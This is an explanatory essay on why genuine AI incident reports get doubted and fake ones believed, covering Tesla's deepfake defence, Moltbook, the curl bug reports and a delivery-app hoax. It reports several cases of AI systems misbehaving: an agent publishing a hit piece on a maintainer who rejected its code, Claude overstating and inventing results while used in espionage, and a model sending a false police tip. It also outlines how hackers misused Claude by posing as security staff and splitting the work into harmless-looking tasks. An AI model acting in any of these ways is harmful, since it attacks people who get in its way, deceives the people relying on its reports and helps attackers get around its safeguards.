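In court, a party can gain from calling evidence fake even if the judges never believe it. Dashti gives the example of a military commander who says somebody cloned the voice on a recording of an unlawful order. The claim may delay the trial, force both sides to pay for experts, or lead the judges to give the recording less weight. The commander's supporters can also repeat the claim in public.

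Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, reports that very few deepfakes have been submitted as evidence in court, but that parties do dismiss authentic evidence as fake without supporting the claim. Lawyers who knowingly present a forgery risk losing their licence. They presumably risk less by questioning the other side's evidence, which would explain why unsupported claims of fakery became a problem before deepfaked evidence did. The tactic can fail, as it did for Tesla, but a researcher quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) fears that if it continues, jurors will give authentic footage little or no weight.

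The tactic of calling genuine evidence fake has not spread to every kind of court. The TRUE project studies trust in footage recorded by ordinary people. Its researchers wrote *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* for the Academy of Social Sciences before June 2025, and had not by then seen anyone use the tactic in proceedings over mass atrocities. They expected it might become popular as more deepfakes circulated from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

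Delay could be especially useful to a company that disputes a warning about its AI system. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days and nobody makes it keep them, a month of arguing about whether a user forged a screenshot is enough for the best evidence to disappear.

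## Genuine reports of AI incidents that were doubted

Some people who doubt a report of an AI incident suspect that the evidence is forged, a doubt Tesla raised in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Others accept the evidence as genuine but think a human did what the report blames on an AI. Still others think the publisher gains by exaggerating the report, or has left out the details that would let anyone check it. A deepfake detector can help only with doubts about whether the evidence is authentic.

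### Tesla and the recordings of Elon Musk

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work in California using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The car left its lane, sped up and hit a concrete barrier at more than 70 miles per hour, killing him. Evidence indicated that he was playing a video game on his phone at the time, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). His family sued in 2019, arguing that Tesla and Elon Musk had repeatedly exaggerated what the software could do.

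Tesla did not deny that Autopilot was on. It said that the system had alerted Huang three times during the drive because his hands were off the wheel. The argument about deepfakes instead concerned recorded talks and interviews in which Musk described Autopilot. In August 2022 the family's lawyers asked Tesla to confirm that Musk had made the recorded statements. Tesla replied that it could neither admit nor deny this, because it could not verify recordings that other people had made. In February 2023 the court told the company to investigate further. Tesla then asked Musk, who could not recall the details.

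Tesla (2023) defended this answer in a court filing on 20 April. Its lawyers wrote that Musk was the subject of many deepfakes and that a Google search for "Elon Musk deepfake generator" immediately brought up instructions for making more. They argued that a forger who could fake a whole interview could also fake a few words of one. They came closest to a reason for doubting a particular recording when they cited a fake TED talk in which Musk seemed to discuss cryptocurrency, since some of the disputed remarks also came from a TED talk. But they also repeated Tesla's earlier answer that it did not expect that anyone had altered the files.

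The judge, Evette Pennypacker, objected that famous people could then say whatever they liked in public and "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake". Pennypacker ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours, but only about whether he was the person in the recordings. Nayak and O'Kane (2023) report in *Elon Musk’s lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety* that Tesla's lawyer said at the hearing that the company had not meant to suggest the videos were deepfakes and had raised the issue because deepfakes exist.

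Tesla also had a better argument. The family's lawyers had sent it audio and video files without saying where they came from, and had refused to say when asked. Pennypacker ordered them to identify the sources, and in May they supplied web addresses for all but one of the recordings. One of Tesla's lawyers then swore that the company could compare the files with the online versions and would be able to admit that they were authentic (Miller, in *Declaration of Lauren O. Miller in Support of Tesla, Inc.’s Motion*). Tesla (2023) later told the court that it had sent the family its new answers on 26 May and that Musk no longer needed to be questioned. The company settled the lawsuit in April 2024, the day before the trial was due to begin, so no jury weighed the recordings.

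Anyone asked to vouch for a file can reasonably want to know where it came from. Once Tesla knew, it could check the recordings without a deepfake expert. The fact that people often make fakes of Musk did not help the court decide about these recordings. Dashti requires a specific ground for doubt for the same reason. Tesla's last answer came almost eight months after its first, although arguments over relevance and the missing sources explain part of the delay.

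### Who attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun on GitHub, a code-sharing website, proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, concluded that the account belonged to an AI agent and rejected the change, because the project's maintainers want a human involved in new contributions. The account then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice, and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code.

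Anyone could read the post and the discussion, so the attack was clearly real, but people questioned who had carried it out. The account seemed to use OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on the open internet with little supervision. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short commentary with the same title as Shambaugh's own account, Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but added that an owner could easily prompt one to do it.

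A reporter for 404 Media wrote to Shambaugh and to an email address that appeared to belong to the account, but got no reply. The reporter concluded in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that there was no way to know whether an agent had acted autonomously or a human was pretending to be an AI. This caution was sensible because people had recently posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

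Meanwhile, the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about the attack that contained invented quotations. Shambaugh pointed out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had never said or written them. Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026) reports that Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, was working in bed with a fever when he tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. The tool failed, possibly because Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI tools. Edwards asked ChatGPT to help him understand why, and mistook a paraphrase it produced for Shambaugh's words.

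Ars Technica withdrew the whole article on the day it appeared, and Edwards later lost his job. The only invented quotations were comments attributed to Shambaugh, so removing them would not have weakened the evidence for the attack. But Shambaugh reports that some people took the retraction to mean that the story was wrong. He asked the site to restore the text and specify its errors. In this small case, AI-generated text weakened a true report even though nobody involved was trying to deceive anyone.

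Shambaugh then examined the account's public activity on GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show whether somebody had told the software to attack him.

### What the operator disclosed

Six days after the attack, the person running the agent came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published much of their statement. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and claimed to have supervised it with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their only feedback to the agent afterwards was "you should act more professional". The denial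 includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which appears to be missing a "not".

The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when right, but none to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added.

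Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an agent. He supported the first explanation by noting that the account had produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have by hand. The operator's statement also seemed to have a different author, because it had spelling mistakes and the curly apostrophes of a word processor, while the agent's posts had straight ones.

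These are the victim's own estimates. The operator posted the statement on the agent's blog, which shows that they controlled the blog but not what instructions the agent had received a week earlier. The personality file could be made up. The prompts sent to the AI models would probably settle the question, but the operator had switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

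Software that detects AI-written text would not help here, because an AI wrote the post under both of the more likely explanations. Shambaugh argues that which one is correct matters less than people think, since either way somebody can now harass strangers easily and without being traced. That is true for the victims, but developers would need to respond differently to each explanation. If the operator ordered the attack, the case is a warning about people misusing agents. If not, it is a warning that an agent with fairly ordinary instructions can attack someone who gets in its way.

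### Anthropic's report of AI-run espionage

In the Shambaugh case the public could read what the agent had written, but when Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, outsiders had only the company's description. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the hackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. In one example, it worked for one to four hours before a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

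Critics complained mainly about what the report left out. Reports of this kind usually include *indicators of compromise*, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the digital fingerprints of their files. Other organisations can search their own systems for these traces to find out whether they are also victims. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published none, so other organisations could not make this check. The report also named none of the roughly 30 targets, so journalists did not know whom to ask.

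Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence", according to the technology news site The Stack. A security specialist writing as djnn said the paper "smells like bullshit" because so little of it was verifiable. The Stack also reports that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security promoted a model's ability to find complex software flaws, using an example in which the model seemed to have made up both the flaw and the fix.

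This history is a fair reason to want more evidence from Anthropic. Anthropic could also have provided more. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published a report on suspected Chinese hackers using language models, and it included indicators of compromise. The hackers Anthropic described mostly used freely available tools, so file fingerprints might not have helped much, but Anthropic presumably had other traces, such as the network addresses they connected from.

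However, a motive to exaggerate is not evidence that a particular claim is false. LeCun worked for a competitor, so he had an interest too. Anthropic's report also contains admissions that do not help promote its product. The hackers got into only a handful of their targets, and Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work.

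The experts quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly doubted how much Claude had done by itself. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the story was probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the top figure of 90% hard to believe and thought existing scripts could have made the hackers similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the important change was the AI's role in coordinating the attacks, and he disagreed with those who dismissed them as basic.

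Mitrokotsa's point about scripts weakens Anthropic's argument. The company inferred that Claude was working autonomously partly because requests reached several per second. No human could type that fast, but an ordinary script can send requests at that rate while people make the decisions. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only how the hackers used Claude. Its records would omit any work they did elsewhere, which could make the human share look too small. The 80% to 90% figure may be right, but the published evidence does not establish it.

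### The charge of hype against Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a similar accusation in April 2026, this time over a warning about a model's abilities. It said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. It released the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk. By 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) was reporting that the early fears looked exaggerated and that some security specialists considered the wider response overblown.

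The sceptics had a reasonable case. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that outside testing had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and no catastrophe followed. Even Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer on Mythos had drawn complaints of alarmism, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

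Unlike the espionage report, this warning concerned something outsiders could test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the model improved on earlier ones, most clearly in simulated attacks that require many steps. The institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months by February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond the faster trend.

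The most thorough public review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The group separated finding a flaw from writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), two abilities that Anthropic's announcement had mentioned together. It combined about 15 tests, most of them measuring exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

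Epoch AI also found two innocent reasons why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Some tests were also too easy to separate the models, because both scored near the maximum. Sceptics who relied on these results had read them correctly, but the results could not support a general conclusion about the released model.

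The sceptics had a stronger case on finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The best evidence for this comes from curl, a widely used and heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools.

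Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed. It judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in writing exploits was real and large, but that it was unclear whether the model was better at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The evidence therefore supported part of Anthropic's warning, and the critics were right that another part went further than the evidence.

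The lack of a catastrophe is only weak evidence against the warning. Anthropic had restricted the model so that defenders could repair their software first, and if they succeeded, the warning would look exaggerated. By late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, were warning that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, inferred that the agencies believed nobody could now stop malicious actors from getting such abilities.

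### How much of the doubt synthetic media caused

Anthropic's critics could have raised all of their doubts even if AI were unable to forge anything, because none depended on the company's documents being forgeries. The doubt about Shambaugh's attacker was also mostly about a hidden instruction, which a person could have given to any automated program.

The argument Tesla's lawyers made depended on deepfakes being possible, but their underlying objection was to vouching for an unsourced file. They could have raised it in 1990, when a skilled editor could already alter a tape. Deepfakes made the objection sound more reasonable, but it still did not convince the judge. The Ars Technica retraction is the other case where AI-made material mattered. There, a reporter's mistake made some readers doubt a true story.

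In these cases, synthetic media caused a small part of the doubt. Missing records and distrust of Anthropic caused much more, so better detection software would have changed very little. People also believe some alarming reports that reach them through companies and text. For example, they widely accepted that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

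But four prominent disputes are a poor sample. Each attracted reporters, lawyers or researchers who had time to investigate, while a user whose genuine screenshot nobody believes may never get that attention. None of the four depended on footage of a robot, drone or self-driving car causing harm.

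## Fabricated reports: who believed them and how they were exposed

Fact-checkers have traced several of the most popular online clips of robots attacking people to film-makers and animators. Some of the clips are older than the AI tools that can now make such footage. Other hoaxes about AI have relied on forged company documents or on people pretending to be AI agents. Comparing the older cases with the newer ones helps to show what AI has added to hoaxers' methods.

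### Robot attacks before and after AI video

In February 2018 Linda Moulton Howe, who studies UFOs, told an audience that four military robots had shot dead 29 people in a Japanese laboratory. She attributed the story to an anonymous former US Marine who had done contract work for American intelligence agencies. Czopek (2023) reports in *Video of robot attacking people is computer-generated parody* that the story was still circulating five years later. Somebody had added clips of robots attacking humans to a recording of Howe's talk, and Facebook users had shared the edited video nearly 5,000 times. One user commented, "I keep thinking every video is a movie til it's not."

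The clips were from Corridor Digital, a Los Angeles production company that used motion capture and computer graphics to parody Boston Dynamics' robots. It had published a disclaimer with each video. Howe had named neither the victims nor the laboratory, Czopek found no credible news reports of the deaths, and Japan's economy ministry told Reuters that it knew of no basis for the story. The lack of reports is strong evidence against the story, because 29 deaths would have left bereaved families and led to a police inquiry and local news coverage. It would be much weaker evidence if the story were about an AI agent misbehaving on a company's private server.

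Another clip, which looks like security footage from a warehouse, shows a robot smashing a conveyor belt and then throwing a box at a worker, who falls over. An Instagram post in May 2023 presented it as real. O'Rourke (2023), in *Are we seeing a machine uprising?*, used a TikTok username visible in the clip to find the original. The co-owner of a small film company in the US state of Georgia had posted it in January 2022, and the company had told commenters on that post that it made the scene in Blender, an animation program.

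AI-made versions followed, including a 48-second video in February 2026. It showed about a dozen humanoid robots holding machine guns on a shooting range, with snowy mountains and a Chinese flag behind them. One X post that presented it as a real test had more than 1.5 million views, and another user claimed that China had deployed over 10,000 robot soldiers. A second video, of robots fighting among ruined houses, got more than 680,000 views on one post in less than a day. In *Fact check*, an investigation for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Steinwehr (2026) concluded that both videos were AI-generated.

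Steinwehr found a sharper copy of the first video and went through it frame by frame. In it, a magazine vanishes from a rifle two seconds after a robot loads it, a man's hand melts into his radio, and a robot walks through a pile of sandbags. A ballistics expert noticed that some shots eject no cartridge case. The most conclusive evidence was on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, where a user had posted both videos and labelled them AI-generated. Someone else had then edited the second to look like a report from Chinese state television, with a logo missing some characters.

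In all these cases, with or without AI, the original makers had said or readily admitted that their work was fiction, and the people who copied it left that out. AI did make such scenes easier to produce, since the earlier clips came from film companies, while a single Bilibili user posted both robot army clips. Generators will probably stop making the mistakes with hands and sandbags. Finding the original upload should remain a way to expose fabrications for longer, but only when the maker has published one and isn't trying to deceive anybody.

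The view counts are a poor measure of how many people believed the videos, because some users who posted the first one with the false claim also suggested that it might be AI-generated. The investigation did not establish whether anyone is testing armed humanoid robots. Unitree, the Chinese company whose robots the videos imitate, did not answer Deutsche Welle's questions, and Steinwehr wrote that such tests could be under way. If genuine footage of a test ever leaks, anyone who wants to dismiss it could cite these two videos.

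### The delivery-app whistleblower

In the first days of January 2026, an anonymous Reddit account posted what it said was the confession of a software engineer who was about to resign from a large food delivery company. According to the post, the company slowed down ordinary deliveries to make its priority service look faster, and charged customers a fee that paid for lobbying against drivers' unions. The most serious claim was that an algorithm gave each driver a "desperation score". The post said that drivers who quickly accepted badly paid orders late at night scored high, and that the system then stopped showing them better-paid orders because they would work for less.

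If true, this would have been an AI incident affecting a great many people. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* says it was easy to believe because of the industry's history, including DoorDash's treatment of drivers' tips and Uber's secret system for evading law enforcement. Casey Newton, the journalist who runs Platformer, wrote to the account and got a reply on the messaging app Signal nine minutes later.

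Newton asked for proof of identity, and the supposed engineer sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred. Newton then asked for anything that would support the allegations. The next morning he received an 18-page document labeled with the name of an Uber "Marketplace Dynamics Group" and marked "Confidential" across every page. It was full of charts and formulas describing the system behind the score. It also supported every other claim in the post and contained a proposal to listen through drivers' phones for crying or arguments so that the company could adjust its offers.

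The document fooled Newton at first. It looked like many AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. Meanwhile the source said that other reporters had it too, and asked when he would publish.

Newton asked the source whether a current or former colleague could help explain the document, and became suspicious when the source answered "Not really". He uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which can detect SynthID, an invisible mark that Google's tools add to images they make. According to Gemini, Google AI had made or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and later deleted the Signal account.

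He also showed the document to a former engineer at a ride-hailing company, who found mistakes in it. The engineer explained that companies describe their experiments in short, narrow papers and do not write down plans for exploiting workers and escaping regulation. Readers had noticed other problems. The post's author claimed to be using library wifi for safety, which one sceptic thought was an odd precaution for a software engineer, and the English in the post was much better than in the author's replies to comments.

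Some of these checks would be easier to evade next time than others. The SynthID test succeeded because the forger had used a Google tool, and it might have found nothing if the image had come from another company's generator. The engineer's objections depended on knowing how such companies work, which a forger could learn or ask a chatbot to imitate. The request for a colleague would be harder to evade, because the forger would need an accomplice or a second false identity that could survive a reporter's questions.

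Newton's investigation exposed the source, but it could not rule out that some delivery company scores its drivers this way, and the executives who denied it had an obvious interest in doing so. Without the badge and document as evidence, though, the allegation had no more support than any other anonymous post.

By then the post had spread widely. It collected about 87,000 upvotes and 5,000 comments on Reddit, and a screenshot of it had more than 36 million views on X, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax*. In *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, Jones (2026) reports that some news outlets had lent the allegations credibility. DoorDash's chief executive said publicly that the post was not about his company. An Uber executive said the same of Uber Eats and suspected that somebody had made up the whole story.

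The people who spread the story had read a few paragraphs of text and found them plausible. Hardly any had seen the forged evidence, which the source had sent privately to Newton and, by the source's own account, to other reporters. A person who wrote well could have invented the text in 2010, without AI. AI's clearest contribution came later, when a journalist asked for proof and the source was able to forge it.

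A DoorDash spokeswoman told Axios that the company would have responded the same way if it had known the post was a hoax, because a company has to answer quickly while millions of people are reading. DoorDash also published a blog post, partly so that AI chatbots would find it. This is sensible for an innocent company, but a guilty one could do the same.

### Why a long document used to be good evidence

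Newton explains that the document would once have seemed highly credible because it would have taken so long to put together. Few people would have written 18 pages of technical prose, with diagrams, just to trick a reporter. Now a chatbot can produce such a document in minutes, and an image generator can make the badge in seconds.

A long internal document used to be good evidence that a leak was genuine, and Bayes' rule shows how easier forgery weakens that evidence. Suppose that one in ten anonymous leaks to a newspaper is genuine, and that 30% of genuine leakers can provide such a document. If forging one takes weeks, perhaps 1% of hoaxers will do it. A genuine leaker is then 30 times as likely as a hoaxer to provide one, and receiving it raises the chance that the leak is genuine from 10% to 77%. If forging takes minutes and 30% of hoaxers do it, receiving the document leaves the chance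 at 10%.

A long supporting document can even make a leak less likely to be genuine, because a hoaxer can produce whatever the reporter asks for, while a genuine leaker can send only the files they have access to and risks getting caught with each one. To use invented figures, if 60% of hoaxers supply a long document, receiving one lowers the chance that the leak is genuine to about 5%. The Uber document fits this pattern. It confirmed every claim in the Reddit post, including several that had no place in a paper about system design, whereas real evidence is usually patchier.

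Forgers with a strong enough motive have long been willing to do the work. In 2004 the American programme *60 Minutes* broadcast allegations about President George W. Bush's military service that turned out to rest on forged documents. In 2017 Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, mixing real ones with fakes to make the fakes look more authentic. Now a bored prankster can attempt what used to take a spy agency or a determined enemy. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes a newsletter on digital deception, guessed that the delivery hoax was only a prank, but told Platformer that time spent on it was time "you did not spend on real leads".

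Reporters can still ask for things that are hard to fake, such as a name, a work history that goes back years or a colleague willing to talk. Newton's source refused, saying other news organisations had wanted more personal information than was safe to give. A real employee of an AI company might truthfully say the same. Now that forgery is easy, anonymous people can no longer rely on the proof that was easiest for them to offer, and giving the proof that remains could lose them their jobs. Some genuine warnings will fail for this reason, even though no one judged them fake.

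### People posing as agents on Moltbook

Some humans passed as AI on Moltbook, the social network meant for AI agents, whereas the forger in the delivery case used AI to pass as a human insider. Moltbook became famous at the end of January 2026, when some of its agents appeared to want encrypted channels where people could not read their messages. One technology site reported that an AI was calling on others to invent a secret language, and Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.

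Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. He shared screenshots of a post whose author complained that agents were always performing for a human audience and asked for private spaces. *MIT Technology Review* later found that a person posing as a bot had written the post, according to Business Today (2026).

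Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, reports that one researcher traced the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

Karpathy knows far more about language models than most people who saw those posts, but that knowledge was little help, because an expert could not tell from a screenshot who had typed the text any better than a beginner could. If anything, an agent is easier to imitate convincingly than an engineer, since nobody knows how an agent with secret plans would sound. Reporters also could not tell at first whether software or a person was behind the account that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

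Real agents did write some of the posts, but those also needed careful reading. The models behind them had already been trained and were not learning from what happened on the site. Kahn argues that they asked for private channels because their training text is full of science fiction and Reddit posts by users who want to move to private messages. The training text also included news stories from 2017 claiming that Facebook had shut down two chatbots out of fear after they invented a language. In fact, the researchers had only changed the settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the experiment, called the Moltbook posts "an echo of an echo of an echo".

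Moltbook's agents could still cause harm because they could use software and act on their owners' computers, and Kahn accepts that a bot imitating a plot could do real damage. A warning about what the agents were able to do would have been justified, but the warning drawn from the screenshots was about what they intended, and the screenshots were very weak evidence of that.

Moltbook had serious faults that outsiders could test for. Within minutes of browsing the site, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change its main database. In *Hacking Moltbook*, they report that the database exposed 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and the access keys of 1.5 million agents, which would have let a stranger take over any account. The records listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site had no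 way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, and a person could post as one with a simple command.

The researchers altered a post to prove that they could. So while the database was open, even a post under a well-known agent's name was no proof that the agent had written it.

Unlike the screenshots, Wiz's warning could be verified. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently discovered the same fault, and Moltbook's operators could test the claim themselves. They closed the last security hole a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted them.

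### Who has to read the reports

A hoax that takes a few minutes to write can take up many hours of its recipients' time. The best records of this come from curl, the data-transfer program in which Claude Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw. They concern security faults in ordinary software, not AI incidents, but curl's maintainers, like newsrooms and regulators, have to work out which of the alarming reports they receive from strangers are true.

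From April 2019, the curl project paid $500 to $10,000 for reports of real security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that about one report in six used to be correct. After people began asking chatbots to find flaws and sending in the answers, that share fell to one in 20 or 30, according to a talk by Stenberg summarised in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). The team then had to read three to five times as many reports to find one real flaw.

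Some of the reports were elaborate. One from May 2025 described a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It included a demonstration, details of the test set-up and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. Stenberg wasted a lot of time on it before concluding that the function it named did not exist in curl and that the debugger session was fake. The detail had persuaded an experienced reader to keep going, as it had with the Uber document.

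The project tried several remedies. It asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little. Finally, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project would stop paying rewards, which it did on 31 January. Early figures a few days later suggested that this might not make much difference either.

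Then the false reports nearly disappeared. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports confirmed as real flaws had recovered to about 15% or 16%, even though almost every report now involved AI and reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. The end of the rewards may have driven some people away, but when a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The AI tools had become good enough to find real faults.

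This made Stenberg's signs of a worthless report less reliable. He had told his audience to look for excessive politeness, perfect English and too many bullet points, which were useful clues while most AI-written reports were wrong. Once nearly all reports used AI, the good ones had the same style. Some people urged curl to reject such reports on sight, which would have meant discarding real warnings. Stenberg replied on his blog that ignoring real flaws because an AI had found them would leave users vulnerable, and complained that many people still believed invented reports were a problem.

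True reports can also overwhelm the people who read them. During 2026 curl began to receive more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The project refused all security reports throughout July to give its maintainers a rest, so anyone who found a dangerous flaw that month had to wait until August to report it. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. From 26 October, the team asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where others could help assess them. Stenberg acknowledged that this gave attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but wrote that the key maintainers were overloaded and had to act "to survive".

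The team could still respond quickly to a serious warning. On 15 September it received a report from Luna Tong of Anthropic, who had used the company's new scanning tool to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. The report included a complete set-up in which the maintainers could watch the attack happen, and they confirmed the flaw within hours. The fake HTTP/3 report had also contained a demonstration, but a demonstration helps only if it works when someone else runs it. Reports of AI incidents can rarely include one that others can reproduce, because a model may behave differently the second time and the developer has the records of the original incident.

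The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police was also submitted through a form that anybody could fill in. Nobody at Anthropic had asked the model to mislead the police. When the company told them about the tip in October, the police searched the website's records and found it marked as spam. The Associated Press reports that it had never reached them.

The department was angry all the same, and replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". One false tip does little harm, but agents can fill in forms much faster than people can read them. If many agents submitted false tips by accident, a tip line could end up like curl in 2025, with a few real messages among dozens of invented ones. The police would then rely more on their spam filter, and if it discarded a message from a real witness, no company would alert them to the mistake.

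## Emergency response when warnings may be fake

Some warnings need a response before anyone can know whether they are true, because the danger may arrive first. Railways, flood agencies and police forces handled doubtful reports long before AI could forge them, so their experience is a useful guide to what might happen after a doubtful warning about an AI system.

### The bridge at Lancaster

The fake picture that stopped trains at Lancaster appeared after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District late on 3 December 2025. Nobody reported any damage, but the picture seemed to show a badly broken Carlisle Bridge, which carries the railway over the River Lune. According to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025), Network Rail learned of the picture at half past midnight and immediately stopped all trains over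 the bridge so that engineers could inspect it. The bridge was undamaged, and services resumed after about an hour and a half.

The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight services (1News, *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, 2025). Network Rail complained that such hoaxes cost taxpayers money and add to its frontline teams' workload. The OECD's monitor classed the case as an incident because the picture had disrupted critical infrastructure. The bridge was undamaged, so all of that harm came from the response.

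Misbar wrote that Network Rail had fallen for the hoax. The transport minister responsible gave a different account when a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would stop AI images from halting trains. In *Railways*, a written answer dated 22 December, Hendy (2025) said that Network Rail had treated the picture like any "unsolicited and unconfirmed report", such as a phone call from a member of the public. Its staff can tell drivers to proceed with caution, stop trains or send someone to look. Meanwhile, they check the report against security cameras, sensors on the structure and what drivers have seen.

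On the minister's account, nobody had to decide whether the picture was real before stopping the trains. He had an obvious interest in making Network Rail look competent, but the timeline fits his account. He did not say which check settled the question, or whether a camera could have settled it sooner.

### When to act on a doubtful warning

A simple rule explains why stopping the trains could be right even if the picture was probably fake. Let p be the chance that a warning is true, C the cost of a needless response, and L the loss from failing to respond to a true warning, over and above what the response would have cost. Responding wastes C if the warning is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Ignoring the warning loses L if it is true, so its expected cost is p × L. Responding is the better choice when

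p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If ignoring a true warning would be as bad as acting on a false one, responders should act only when the warning is more likely true than false. If ignoring it would be 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5%. If a train running onto a collapsed bridge would be 1,000 times as bad as a 90-minute closure, the threshold is 0.1%. Network Rail would then have been right to stop the trains even if it was 99% sure that the picture was fake.

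A low threshold for responding protects true warnings from the mistakes people make when judging by eye. When only one report in ten is genuine, a report that the judge from the earlier examples rejects as fake still has about a 6% chance of being true. If L is 20 times C, the threshold is about 5%, so the report still narrowly justifies a response.

The protection disappears if fakes become common enough. If 99 reports in 100 are fake, even a report that the judge accepts has only a 1.5% chance of being true, which is below the 5% threshold. An operator who followed the rule would ignore all such reports, including the few that are true. Fakes could therefore stop people from responding to real emergencies even if no one is careless or gullible.

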